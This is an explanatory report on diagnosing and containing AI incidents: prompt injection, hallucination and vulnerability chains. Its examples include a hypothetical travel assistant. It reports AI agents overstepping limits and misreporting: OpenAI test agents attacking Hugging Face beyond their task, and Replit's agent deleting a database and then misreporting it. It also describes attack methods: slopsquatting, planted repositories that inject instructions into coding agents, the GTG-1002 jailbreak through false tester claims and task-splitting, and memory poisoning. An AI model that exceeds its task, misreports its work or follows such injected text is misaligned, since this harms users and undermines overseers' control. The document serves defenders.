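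Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent package names. They collected 576,000 code samples by giving 16 models programming tasks, some taken from the forum Stack Overflow and others written by a model from descriptions of popular packages. Code doesn't always show which packages it needs, so they read the install commands and also asked each model which packages the code and the task required. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registries' lists of January 2024. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the names they recommended, and open-source models invented 21.7%. Altogether, the models invented 205,474 different names.

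An attacker needs a name that the model will produce again. The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models. These figures come from a November 2026 revision. Earlier versions reported higher rates, partly because they counted some correct code as wrong when a Python program referred to a package by a different name from the one used to install it. The comparison with 2024 is approximate because Churilov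 works alone and took the names only from the generated text, without also asking the models.

Other models can do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some very small. Without defences, 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Retrieval reduced this to 11.5%.

A mistake by Churilov provides some evidence on whether anyone registers these names. In April 2026, Churilov accidentally published the list of 104 names that all the models invent, and it stayed public for six months. By November, somebody had registered one of them, and that package was empty. People had also registered 24 of 2,178 invented names that Churilov hadn't published, about the same share. Most of those 2,178 names came from only one or a few models. One of the 24 packages had contained malware, and Churilov didn't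 inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

This suggests the danger to any one programmer is still small. If about 3% of a model's answers contain an invented name and strangers register 1% of those names, roughly 3 answers in 10,000 point to a package that a stranger has registered, and most of those packages may be harmless. The rate would rise if attackers registered the names that models invent most often, and registration is free.

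*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names small local models invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes, a far higher figure than Churilov's. The two figures measure different things, because *Names Can Hurt* included some prompts designed as bait and counted a name as invented even if a package with that name existed. Its result still shows that checking whether a package exists is a weak defence.

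An invented package name can spread even without an attacker. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido registered "react-codeshift", a name that a model had apparently made by blending two real ones. It first appeared in a batch of 47 agent skills that a model had written. TechTarget's *Slopsquatting explained* reports that the name had reached 237 code repositories, and that agents were trying to install the package daily before Eriksen registered it. The article also quotes a security executive who says most organisations he talks to don't have this risk on any audit checklist, because it fits no existing category.

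### From hallucination to injection

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, used hallucinations to deliver prompt injections. Users often ask a coding agent to download a project from GitHub by its name alone. The full address also contains the owner's name, which models often made up for recent projects. The researchers registered wrong addresses that models were likely to produce and put instructions in the projects there. An agent that went to one of these addresses read the instructions and often followed them.

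The table gives results for three coding agents. In these runs, the instructions were for the agent to run the researchers' code on the user's computer.

| Agent and model | Fetched the planted project | Then followed the instructions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 7 | 25% |
| GitHub Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 7 | 35% |
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% |

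Copilot Chat fetched the planted project in only about a third of the runs but then followed the instructions every time. Windsurf always fetched it but didn't carry out the instructions in 7 of the 20 runs. Although the attack was the same, the makers of the two products would gain most from different repairs. The samples are small and some of the models are old, but a version of the attack with invented agent skills succeeded in 40% to 100% of the runs on three general assistants that used newer models. The researchers reported the problem to the companies before publishing.

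### When the attacker's model makes things up

Attackers have to deal with hallucinations as well. GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the group that used Claude in the 2025 espionage campaign. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators jailbroke Claude by telling it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and by splitting the work into tasks that looked innocent one at a time.

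Claude then looked for flaws in the targets' software, wrote exploits and tried stolen credentials. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. But Claude often overstated its results, claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presenting publicly available information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check everything.

Anthropic described these false claims in November 2025 as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle may be smaller now that newer models test their own exploits, as Mythos Preview did for Cloudflare. The false claims could also mislead the victims. Claude kept the campaign's records, including lists of stolen credentials, and an organisation that obtained those records could not assume that every entry was real.

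In May 2026 Google's security researchers reported an exploit that criminals had probably built with AI. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* describes a script that got past two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool if the attacker already had a valid username and password. The flaw was real. The developer had written an assumption about whom to trust into the tool, and it contradicted the tool's own login rules. But the script also contained a hallucinated CVSS severity score. Google treated the score and the script's textbook formatting as signs of AI authorship.

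Google warned the developer before the criminals could carry out their planned mass attack, and a patch followed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably also hindered the attack. An analyst who dismissed the script as nonsense because of its invented score would have missed a real flaw.

The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have received AI-written reports of vulnerabilities that curl doesn't have. A false report can look as professional as a true one, so somebody has to examine the code. Nobody has broken into anything, but checking these reports leaves the maintainers less time for real flaws.

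### When none of them fits

The ChatGPT leak of March 2023 was none of the three, because a single software bug caused it. Some failures that involve the model's behaviour also fit none of the three categories.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people had asked about something else. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. If so, the model was following its instructions, and "hallucination" is a poor description even of the replies that were false.

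"Prompt injection" comes closer, because someone used text to make the model do what they wanted rather than what the company wanted. But this text was among the developer's own instructions, which a model is supposed to follow, so defences that look for orders in untrusted content would not have caught it. xAI failed to control who could change those instructions, and the same failure can happen with any setting in any software.

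The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is harder to classify. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face's real systems. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and published its findings. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

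For Hugging Face this was an intrusion, so "vulnerability chain" is the nearest of the three labels. It describes how the agents got in, but not why they were attacking Hugging Face. METR's explanation is that the agents were pursuing a task OpenAI had given them and went beyond what the task allowed. That explanation involves neither a stranger's instructions nor a made-up fact, so prompt injection and hallucination don't fit.

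Under McGregor's grouping, the case was a security incident for Hugging Face, whose systems were the target, and an accident for OpenAI, which hadn't intended the harm. Both descriptions are correct, and a report that gave only one would omit information investigators need.

### Recording three things instead of one label

Responders can avoid having to choose a single failure type by recording the entry point, the failed boundary and the harm separately. The entry point is where the incident started, such as an e-mail, an invented name or a changed instruction. The failed boundary is whatever should have stopped it, such as a permission check, a filter or a person's approval. There may be more than one. The harm is what actually happened to someone, not what could have happened.

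| Case | Entry point | Failed boundary | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An outsider's e-mail | The injection detector, the link filter and the list of approved sites | None known |
| react-codeshift | A package name that a model made up | No check on the name before agents tried to install it | None known |
| GTG-1002 | False claims to be security testers, then flaws in the targets' software | Claude's training to refuse, then the targets' access controls | A handful of confirmed intrusions |
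| Exploit of May 2026 | A valid login | The two-factor check | None known |
| False curl reports | A report from outside | None | Maintainers' time |
| ChatGPT leak | A server change that triggered a bug | No check that cached data belonged to the user | Some users saw other people's data |
| Grok | A change to the developer's instructions | Control over who could change them | Unwanted and false replies to the public |
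| Hugging Face | A hacking test at OpenAI | The limits on the test, then Hugging Face's access controls | Unauthorised access to its systems |

McHugh proposes a more detailed record for prompt injections, with seven components that include how the text reached the model, what instructions it contained and how the results got back to the attacker. He argues that without such fields two analysts can't agree whether a jailbreak and a hidden line in a CV are the same kind of thing. His scheme suits specialists who compare many injections, but it doesn't cover the ChatGPT leak, which involved no injected text.

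A three-part record is harder to count than a label, so a company that wants yearly statistics still has to sort its cases into categories. Deciding which boundary failed also takes judgement, as the two scores for EchoLeak show. Responders can reduce that problem by listing every control that could have stopped the incident, without picking the main one.

The parts also become known at different times. The travel company can already fill in one, because it knows that the assistant's reply reached a customer without any check against her file. The harm depends on whether the man exists, and nobody knows the entry point yet. The company should record both as "unknown" until it has evidence, even if someone in the meeting is sure that the assistant hallucinated.

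## How can responders tell which failure they are facing?

The travel company's staff have to work out what happened from one forwarded e-mail and whatever the systems recorded. In the first hours, they should save the evidence and check the reply against the company's own records before looking for an attacker or a software flaw.

### What to save before it changes

Microsoft advises responders to stop the harm before they investigate. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, advises them to take forensic copies before they contain anything. In practice, these recommendations rarely conflict. The company can switch off the refund tool at once because that destroys no evidence. Clearing the agent's memory or deleting a suspicious e-mail can wait a few minutes until someone has made a copy.

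| Evidence | What it can settle | Why it may soon be gone |
|---|---|---|
| The whole context, exactly as the model received it | Whether the man's details, a false fact or an instruction reached the model | The product assembles it afresh for each response and may not keep it |
| Retrieved e-mails and documents in their original form | Who wrote them, when, and whether they contain hidden text | Owners edit and delete files, and attackers take pages down |
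| Every tool call, with the request and the result | Which booking the model asked for, which one it received and whether it made a refund | Many products never log this in detail |
| The model's raw output and the message the customer received | Whether other software changed or misdirected the reply, or the company never sent it | A rerun will probably produce different text |
| The model's version and settings, and the developer's instructions | Whether a rerun is a fair test | The provider may change the model, and staff may edit the instructions while trying to fix the problem |
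| Account and access logs for the mailbox, website and booking system | Whether an intruder logged in or a permission check failed | Systems delete old logs on a schedule |

Other parts of the product may have their own records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) mentions filters, the code that interprets the model's output, and any second model that evaluates the first one's responses. If the travel company uses a second model to approve replies, that model's log should show how it evaluated this reply.

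Copies are of little use if nobody can tell which record is which. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) discusses an agent that cites one of its inputs as "in-3". Unless someone kept the list that links "in-3" to a particular record in that session, an investigator can only guess which record the agent cited. The travel company should therefore export each e-mail together with the number it had in the context.

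### Four questions, in order

**Is the output true?** This question comes first because a clerk can look up the man in the booking system within minutes. She should check his name, hotel, dates and refund separately, because the model could have attached an invented hotel to a real name. The payment records will show whether any money has moved.

Responders should not settle this question by asking the assistant, because its explanation would be more generated text. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* treats an agent's explanation only as a record of what the agent said. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Replit's coding agent, which deleted a customer's production database in July 2025 and then misreported what it had done.

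If the man doesn't exist, hallucination becomes the most likely explanation, though someone could also have planted a false booking for the assistant to find.

**If the output is true, was this user allowed to see it?** The customer has never heard of the man, but a tour operator may have put them both on one group booking and given every member access to it. In that case the reply was odd but was not a leak. If she had no right to see his details, the company has a leak, whatever caused it.

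**Does anything the model read contain the instruction or the false fact?** Staff should search the saved text for both instructions and the man's name, because hidden text doesn't show when e-mails are viewed on screen. Finding his name in a stranger's e-mail would suggest a different cause from finding it in a result from the booking system.

Researchers have built tools for tracing an output back to the text behind it. *TracLLM* (2025) starts with an answer already known to be wrong and searches a long context for the passages that led to it. *AttnTrace* (2025) can do this for an agent's harmful actions. In one test, the researchers planted three malicious texts in the memory of a healthcare agent, which retrieved 50 texts at a time. *PromptLocate* (2025) describes a search for an injected instruction that the researchers had split across three consecutive product reviews.

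In each of these tests, the researchers had planted the malicious text themselves, whereas responders don't know in advance whether there is any to find. TracLLM can also find the text that supports a correct answer, so a passage it picks out influenced the output but isn't necessarily an attack.

**Did any access check fail?** This question usually takes longest to answer, because an engineer has to compare the tool calls with the permissions of the person asking. If the man is real, the engineer can use the record of tool calls to distinguish several explanations that look identical in the reply.

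| Booking the model asked for | Booking it received | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hers | His | A fault in the booking software, or an intruder who altered its records |
| His, after reading text that told it to | His | Prompt injection, with no check on whose booking the agent may look up for her |
| His, with no such text | His | An error by the model, again with no check |
| Hers | Hers | His details came from somewhere else in the context, or other software mixed up two replies |

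Staff should answer all four questions even if an early answer seems to explain everything. A company that stopped investigating after finding a planted instruction could fail to fix a missing access check.

Security alerts belong late in this process. In Microsoft's (2026) playbook for investigating its own AI products, investigators first establish who used the system, when, and through which service, then what the system accessed, and only then consider alerts such as a suspected prompt injection. According to TechInformed, the playbook treats the product's jailbreak flag as a possible sign of an attack, not confirmation. This order makes sense for a public mailbox because it may receive failed injection attempts that have nothing to do with the reply under investigation.

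### Replay tests

Suppose the search finds an e-mail with a hidden paragraph asking for other people's bookings. The paragraph may have caused the leak, or the model may have ignored it. A replay test can help responders decide which. An engineer runs the recorded context through the same model many times, with and without the e-mail, and counts the leaks in each case. The tools must return recorded or simulated results, or the test could issue real refunds.

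Say the leak recurs in 14 of 20 runs with the e-mail and in none of 20 without it. If the e-mail made no difference, the 14 leaks would fall at random among the 40 runs, and the chance of all of them landing in the 20 with the e-mail would be less than two in a million, so the e-mail is almost certainly a cause.

The clean runs do not show that the leak is impossible without it. If the true rate without the e-mail is p, the chance of 20 clean runs is

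(1 − p)^20

This falls to 5% when p is about 14%, so any rate up to 14% is compatible with the result at the usual 95% level. The company would need 59 clean runs to bring that limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. Wang and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula, which puts the limit at about 20% after 15 clean runs and 11% after 30.

A test with no leaks in either condition is even less informative. If the original reply was a one-in-a-thousand event, 20 reruns have a 98% chance of missing it.

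The comparison is fair only if nothing else differs. It is better to delete only the hidden paragraph, because deleting the whole e-mail also makes the context shorter and removes its harmless question about baggage. The replay also has to start before the first suspicious tool call. If the e-mail led the model to look up the man's booking, his details are already in the final context, and the model may repeat them even after the engineer removes the e-mail.

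The other causes should produce different patterns. If the booking system returned the wrong record, the leak should continue after the engineer removes the e-mail and stop when the engineer substitutes the right record. If the model invented the man, his name will probably change from run to run, though Spracklen and colleagues found that models repeat some invented package names every time.

Wang and colleagues have run the widest test of this method so far. They rebuilt publicly reported agent incidents offline, each with a matched control that lacked only the cause named in the report. In the Replit case, the cause was a database shared by the agent's development work and the live site. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs with the shared database, and in none of the 15 runs where the tests used a temporary one. They reproduced the reported harm in 89% of 108 incident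 replications. Agents built on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of the control runs.

These results show that a blamed cause can produce the harm in current models. They can't show that it did so in the original incident, because the researchers had no access to the companies' logs and often used different models. A company that kept its own context and tool records can run a closer test.

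Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of reruns in *When the Playbook Breaks*, written for the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit organisation. They prefer to reconstruct events from logs (which they confusingly call "replay"), because the same malicious prompt may work in one session and fail in the next. This is a good reason not to rely on a single rerun, but repeated runs with a control allow for this variation. Such runs are better evidence than logs of what caused a failure, although logs are still the better evidence of what happened.

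### Combining the evidence

Responders usually have to act on incomplete evidence, and a rough calculation can stop them from clinging to their first guess. Suppose the travel company's staff initially think hallucination is 60% likely, prompt injection 20% and a software flaw 20% (all numbers in this example are invented).

They then find that the name, hotel and dates in the reply match a real customer's record. They estimate that the chance of such a match is 0.01 if the model made the man up, 0.6 if someone injected instructions (which might have asked for something else) and 0.9 if the software has a flaw. To update, they multiply each starting probability by the matching chance:

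- hallucination: 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006
- prompt injection: 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12
- software flaw: 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18

These add up to 0.306. Dividing each by that total gives about 2%, 39% and 59%.

Next, they search everything the assistant read and find no instructions. They put the chance of finding none at 0.9 if the cause is hallucination or a software flaw and 0.1 if it is injection, then repeat the calculation.

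| Stage | Hallucination | Prompt injection | Software flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| The details match a real customer | 2% | 39% | 59% |
| No instructions in anything the assistant read | 3% | 7% | 90% |

After one database lookup, the explanation that had seemed most likely at the start no longer did. This result doesn't depend much on the first guess. If the staff had started with injection at 60% and the others at 20% each, they would still have found a software flaw most likely, at 81%.

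It is much more sensitive to the estimates for each finding. The 0.1 is right only if a search would miss just one injection in ten. If it would miss half of them, the final figures become 2%, 26% and 71%.

The 0.01 may also be too low. If the model invents all of a customer's details, they will hardly ever match a real person. But if it invents only a booking number, that number may easily belong to a real booking, and the booking system will then return a real customer's details. If the staff raise the estimate to 0.3, hallucination and a software flaw become equally likely, at 48% each. The record of tool calls can distinguish the two because it shows which booking the model requested.

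The calculation also assumes that only one of the three causes is present, although they can coexist. A 90% probability of a software flaw doesn't rule out injection. If the staff suspect both, they should add "injection together with a missing check" as a fourth line with its own estimates. They should probably also allow for a cause that isn't on the list. Of 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues studied, 62 had no attacker. In those cases the agent was doing what its task required and missed an ordinary hazard, such as the shared database. The study covers only publicly reported incidents, so that share isn't a starting probability for a strange e-mail, but it is a reason not to assume an attack.

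### What the guides advise

CoSAI, Microsoft, the CSA and OWASP all offer advice on sorting and logging such incidents, OWASP in its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025). They would classify the travel company's possible causes differently.

| Guide | The model made the man up | Prompt injection | A flaw in the booking software | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | A performance failure in one of its lists, with no clear place in the other | Deployment incident | Infrastructure incident, if it involves the AI system's own software | Twelve fields, including prompts, outputs, retrieved documents, tool calls and model version |
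| OWASP | AI incident | A sign of AI compromise while the model is running | Signs of "cyber compromise" | Every signal, in the same system as the company's other logs |
| Microsoft | No obvious category among those it suggests | Probably "model manipulation" | Existing security categories | Who, when and what the system accessed, plus unusual patterns in outputs |
| CSA article | Not an AI security incident | AI security incident | Ordinary security incident | Prompts, outputs, tool calls, retrieval queries and the user's identity |

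The CSA article's definition covers only attacks that are specific to AI. That is reasonable for a security department, but a company that used only this definition would have no procedure for a false answer that costs a customer money. OWASP's definition covers any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to an unintended or harmful result, and OWASP gives Air Canada's chatbot as an example.

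OWASP also offers the closest thing to a diagnostic test, with separate lists of signs for AI and conventional compromises. Some of the signs don't distinguish the two well. A model file that doesn't match its expected fingerprint is on both lists. Unexpected confidential data in a reply is listed as a sign of AI compromise, although the travel company's booking software could produce the same result. Similarly, according to CoSAI's logging advice, a very low model confidence score can indicate either uncertainty or an attacker's influence.

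Timing is also a problem. CoSAI has responders assign an attack category during initial triage, before they collect evidence. OWASP asks them to determine whether the event is an attack or a malfunction before they formally declare an incident. At the travel company, either step would force responders to guess while nobody knows whether the man exists. Microsoft's advice seems better here, since it accepts that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect, and tells responders to continue the process anyway. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* also warns that a longer list of categories can confuse the people sorting incidents unless their training keeps up.

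The guides agree more about logging. Meghnagi and colleagues want a shared identifier on every step of a task, because an attack may run through several agents and tools and look harmless at each one. They also acknowledge that prompts are full of personal data, and suggest strict access controls, time limits and masking. But if the travel company had blacked out every name in its logs, it could not now search them for the man. Replacing each name with a consistent code would protect customers and still allow a match.

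Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether staff who follow any of these guides diagnose failures correctly more often than staff who don't. CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented incident, and Microsoft recommends at least one a year with an AI scenario. These exercises show whether a team can carry out its plan, but the scenario's writer decides the correct diagnosis in advance. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists standard incident categories and evidence formats among the things researchers still need to develop.

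### Where diagnosis fails

The most common obstacle is probably a missing record. TechInformed reports that Microsoft Copilot's audit logs don't contain the full text of prompts and responses, which investigators have to retrieve through separate tools. For some AI applications from other companies, Microsoft records certain interactions only if the customer has turned on a paid option, and it keeps those logs for 180 days. People can also use some agents without logging in, so even a complete log may not identify them.

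*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a case in which logs helped to identify the cause of a failure but were not enough on their own. A research assistant wrote a report with incorrect information about a company's share price. The analyst considered three causes: hallucination, manipulated web pages and a poisoned knowledge base (the application's own store of documents). The application's log recorded the task, the research plan, the addresses of the web pages and the requests to the model. According to the paper, this was enough to rule out hallucination and manipulated web pages. That seems optimistic, because a list of addresses and requests doesn't show what text the model received.

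To repair the damage, someone also had to find the poisoned file among possibly hundreds. The log didn't record which piece of code had loaded which file. The analyst identified 1,895 places in the program where outside content might have entered, but could use the log to rule out only 377. Checking the remaining 1,518 by hand would have taken hours. Cai and colleagues say that logs often lack this detail because developers didn't foresee which steps would matter, or switched logging off for speed or privacy.

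Their own tool, Origin, identified the right place in all eight incidents they tried. But all eight were attacks, so the result doesn't show how Origin would perform when nobody had planted anything. Origin is also designed for applications that follow a fixed sequence of steps, whereas the travel assistant's model chooses its next step.

A replay test can be unreliable if the model has changed, even if the company kept everything else. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that a provider may silently update or retire a model between the incident and the investigation, so the model that produced the harm may no longer exist. The paper calls for a way to attest which version was running at a given time. Until providers offer that, a company can at least record the version name with each response and run its replay tests on the first day. If the leak doesn't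 recur on a newer model, the e-mail may still have caused the original leak.

AI tools used to investigate an incident can also fail. Meghnagi and colleagues note that a model's safety training may make it refuse to analyse a malicious prompt. CoSAI warns that attackers can target the analysis tools themselves. A responder who pastes the travel company's mailbox into a chatbot and asks for a summary may pass the hidden paragraph to a second model.

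Forged data is hardest to recognise because it can look like an accidental error. In an agent data injection, the planted text contains no instruction, so a search for instructions finds nothing and wrongly makes an attack seem less likely. In the earlier example of the wrong 23 kg baggage limit, staff who check only whether the answer is true will conclude that the model hallucinated. If they also search the context for "23 kg", they may find the figure in a document that the assistant retrieved.

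They then need to know who wrote the figure. It may come from last year's rules, but a figure in a stranger's email made to look like a notice from the airline was probably planted. If the figure is in a shared document that forty employees and two contractors can edit, only the edit history can show who changed it and when. The history won't establish whether that person was lying or had misread the airline's website.

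## How do containment and repair differ?

A company can contain all three failures, but the only one it can usually repair completely is a vulnerability chain. After a prompt injection or a hallucination, the model may fail the same way again, so a lasting repair has to make future failures rarer or less harmful.

### Prompt injection

The company should first take away the agent's ability to act. Zenity, which sells security for agents, describes two ways to do this without shutting the agent down completely. Staff can disable one function, such as refunds, or switch the agent to a "safe mode", in which it still analyses and recommends but can't act.

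The agent also has credentials for the mailbox and the booking system, and Microsoft lists revoking an agent's credentials among the containment steps for an injection. Reco's *AI agent incident response runbook* warns that cached sessions and refresh tokens, which let a program renew its access without logging in again, can survive an incomplete revocation. Staff may not notice this, so they should try the old credentials to confirm that they no longer work. They should also replace any password or key in the text the model read, because the model may have sent it to the attacker.

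Next, staff should isolate the planted e-mail. Moving it out of the inbox may not be enough, because the agent may search a separate index that holds its own copy. In CoSAI's sample playbook for tampered product labels, staff remove the item from the index, review it and then rebuild the index. The same text may also appear outside the mailbox. Microsoft's *Detecting and analyzing prompt abuse in AI tools* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini read hostile instructions in a calendar invitation while answering harmless questions.

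Some agents save notes from one task to use in later ones, and a note can outlast the e-mail that led to it. CoSAI describes an attack, MINJA, in which someone with no special access asks ordinary-looking questions that get the agent to store false reasoning in its memory. The agent later retrieves that reasoning when another person asks about the same patient or product. CoSAI's playbook has the team suspend access to that part of the memory, compare the entries with earlier harmless ones, and delete or relabel the bad ones. The *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) from RockCyber, a consultancy, advises copying the memory before deleting anything. An engineer at the travel company should read every note the agent has written since the e-mail arrived, because a summary of planted text may not repeat any of its words.

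The *Agent Behavioral Incident Response Playbook*, published on a personal GitHub site, advises recalling messages that have already gone out and notifying the recipients. Recall rarely works once a message has reached another organisation's mail server, so the company should rely on notifying recipients.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that a lasting repair limits what a deceived model can do. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* adds that an LLM may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends human approval for high-risk actions such as sending e-mail outside the company, and Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (2026) recommends enabling only the tools an agent needs. At the travel company, ordinary code could restrict the agent to the bookings of the customer it is answering, and a member of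 staff could approve each refund.

This kind of repair is also easier to test. If the travel company only rewords the agent's instructions, a few safe replies prove little because, as Microsoft points out, the model may respond differently to the same prompt another time. If the company puts the limit in ordinary code, an engineer can test it without the model by requesting another customer's booking through the agent's account and checking that the system rejects the request. The system will keep rejecting that request, however an attacker words his e-mail. The engineer should still run the original attack and some variations, because they may reveal a route that nobody has restricted.

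### Hallucination

The company should stop the affected use and can often leave the rest running. If the assistant has been telling customers they may check in 23 kg when the limit is 20 kg, the company can send baggage questions to staff while the assistant continues to answer questions about flight times.

That doesn't help customers who already have the wrong answer, so staff also have to find them. OWASP's definition of an incident's "blast radius" includes the number of customers and decisions affected by erroneous output. A search of sent replies for "23 kg" will miss "twenty-three kilos" and "your usual suitcase is fine", so it is safer to read all the baggage replies, starting with those to passengers who fly soonest. Repair may also cost money. In OWASP's account of the Air Canada case, the chatbot's invented policy cost a passenger a refund, and a tribunal ordered the airline to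 compensate him.

The lasting repair depends on how the error arose. If the model answered from its training alone, the product should retrieve the current rules. If the model had the rules and still wrote 23, ordinary code can check the figures in each reply against the rules before the reply is sent. If there is no record to check against, the assistant should decline to answer and pass the question to a person.

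CoSAI's containment measures for a simple chatbot include reducing its temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. A lower temperature makes answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If the model's most probable figure is the wrong limit, "23", lowering the temperature will make the assistant give it more often.

The sign of success is a lower error rate on new questions of the kind customers ask, and a small test can mislead. Suppose the assistant gets 6 of 200 questions wrong before the repair and 2 of another 200 wrong afterwards. If the repair did nothing, each of the eight errors was equally likely to fall in either set. The chance of two or fewer falling in the second set is

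(1 + 8 + 28) / 2^8 = 37/256 ≈ 14%

so the improvement could easily be luck. With 1,000 questions in each set and the same error rates, there would be 30 errors before and 10 after, and the chance would be only about 0.1%. The company should count correct answers and refusals too.

### Vulnerability chains

CoSAI uses the 2019 Capital One breach as a case study, although it didn't involve an LLM. The attacker used a misconfigured firewall to make one of the bank's cloud servers send requests for her, including one to an internal service that issues temporary credentials. The firewall's account had more permissions than it needed, so those credentials gave her access to more than 700 storage areas. She copied the personal data of over 106 million people. The bank had logs of the activity but learned of the breach from an outsider.

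The first step is to cut off access. In CoSAI's playbook for this type of attack, staff isolate the affected server and disable its credentials. Disabling the credentials alone would achieve little, because an attacker who can still send requests through the server can collect their replacements too.

The company should then patch the link it can fix fastest. It should repair the others afterwards, because an attacker may be able to replace the broken link with another flaw. At Capital One, removing the unnecessary permissions would have protected stored data even before anyone corrected the firewall.

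After that, staff should replace every credential the intruder could have seen and find out what he reached. Under CoSAI's playbook, they check the storage logs for how much data was copied, when, and to which addresses. They should also look for anything he left behind that could let him back in after the patches, such as a new account or a rule that forwards mail. The search should start from the earliest date he could have got in, which may be long before anyone noticed.

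Engineers can check whether a repair worked by repeating the exploit, but they need to test each flaw separately. At McHire, a test of the whole chain would have passed as soon as someone changed the default password, even though the more damaging flaw, the missing access check, remained.

### What the playbooks leave out

Five of CoSAI's six sample playbooks deal with text or data that an attacker has planted in prompts, training data, memory or document stores. The sixth deals with the kind of cloud attack that hit Capital One. None covers hallucination, although the document they appear in recommends that companies have a playbook for "hallucination of critical data".

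OWASP's detailed advice covers only attacks, whether on AI systems, supply chains or model providers. This may be because OWASP wrote the guide for security practitioners. Neither organisation gives a procedure for finding and correcting false answers that customers have relied on.

Even on prompt injection, CoSAI's playbook has a gap that matters to the travel company. Staff begin by scanning for known attack wording, and if they find none, the playbook ends. If they find an attack, the next step depends on where it was:

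- In a user's own message, they suspend the session.
- In the agent's configuration, they disable the agent.
- In retrieved content, they filter or re-rank that content and alert the security team.

The stranger's e-mail would count as retrieved content, and the playbook's steps for that category don't include switching off the refund tool. CoSAI's general advice on agents includes disabling tools, so the company should follow that first. CoSAI's cloud playbook has a similar gap. It includes reducing the excess permissions but has no explicit step for repairing the firewall, only one at the end for documenting updates to the firewall's rules.

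OWASP's containment list for attacks on AI systems includes quarantining suspicious sessions, limiting requests and restricting account permissions, but it doesn't mention disabling an agent's tools. For repair, CoSAI suggests new system prompts and better input checks, while OWASP suggests retraining the model on a more secure dataset. Any of these measures may make attacks less successful, but if a company relies on them alone, a successful attack can still get its agent to issue a refund.

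OWASP's example timetable for a critical incident allows 15 minutes for initial containment, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore the service. Fifteen minutes is realistic only if somebody on duty already has the authority to act. Otherwise, as RockCyber points out, staff have to hold a meeting first. Four hours may be enough to quarantine an e-mail, but probably not to redesign an agent's permissions or contact every passenger who received the wrong baggage limit.

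### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

RockCyber notes that poisoned memory and a poisoned document store both produce bad output but need different containment. The three failures can also look alike but need different containment. The table shows what would probably happen at the travel company if staff acted on the wrong cause.

| Actual cause | Staff assume prompt injection | Staff assume hallucination | Staff assume a vulnerability chain |
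|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt injection** | Correct | They correct the reply, but the planted e-mail stays and affects the next customer who asks about that flight | They patch the website and change passwords, but the agent can still follow the planted e-mail with its new credentials |
| **Hallucination** | They block a harmless sender and search the mailbox, while the assistant continues to give false answers | Correct | They hunt for an intruder who doesn't exist, while customers act on a false answer |
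| **Vulnerability chain** | They remove the agent's tools, but the intruder still has access through the website | They reword the prompt, while the intruder stays in the system and copies more data | Correct |

Wrongly blaming hallucination for a failure is probably the most dangerous mistake, because it gives staff a reason to stop looking for an attacker. The first complaints about Claude's 2025 bugs similarly looked like normal variation, though that case was milder and involved no intruder.

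The opposite mistake, looking for an attacker when there is none, can also do harm. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a security vendor's article, says that incidents involving agents often have no attacker. If the travel company receives 800 e-mails a day and 5% are about baggage, 80 more customers could get the wrong baggage limit during a two-day search for an intruder.

### What a team can do before it knows the cause

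Kovrr considers containment the easy part and says that identifying the type of incident takes longer than stopping it. In the meantime, staff can take some steps that help whatever the cause.

| Action | If it is prompt injection | If it is hallucination | If it is a vulnerability chain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have staff approve every reply and refund | Planted instructions can't send data or money without approval | Staff can catch false answers by checking the records | Staff can stop leaks through the assistant, but not through the website | Staff time and slower replies |
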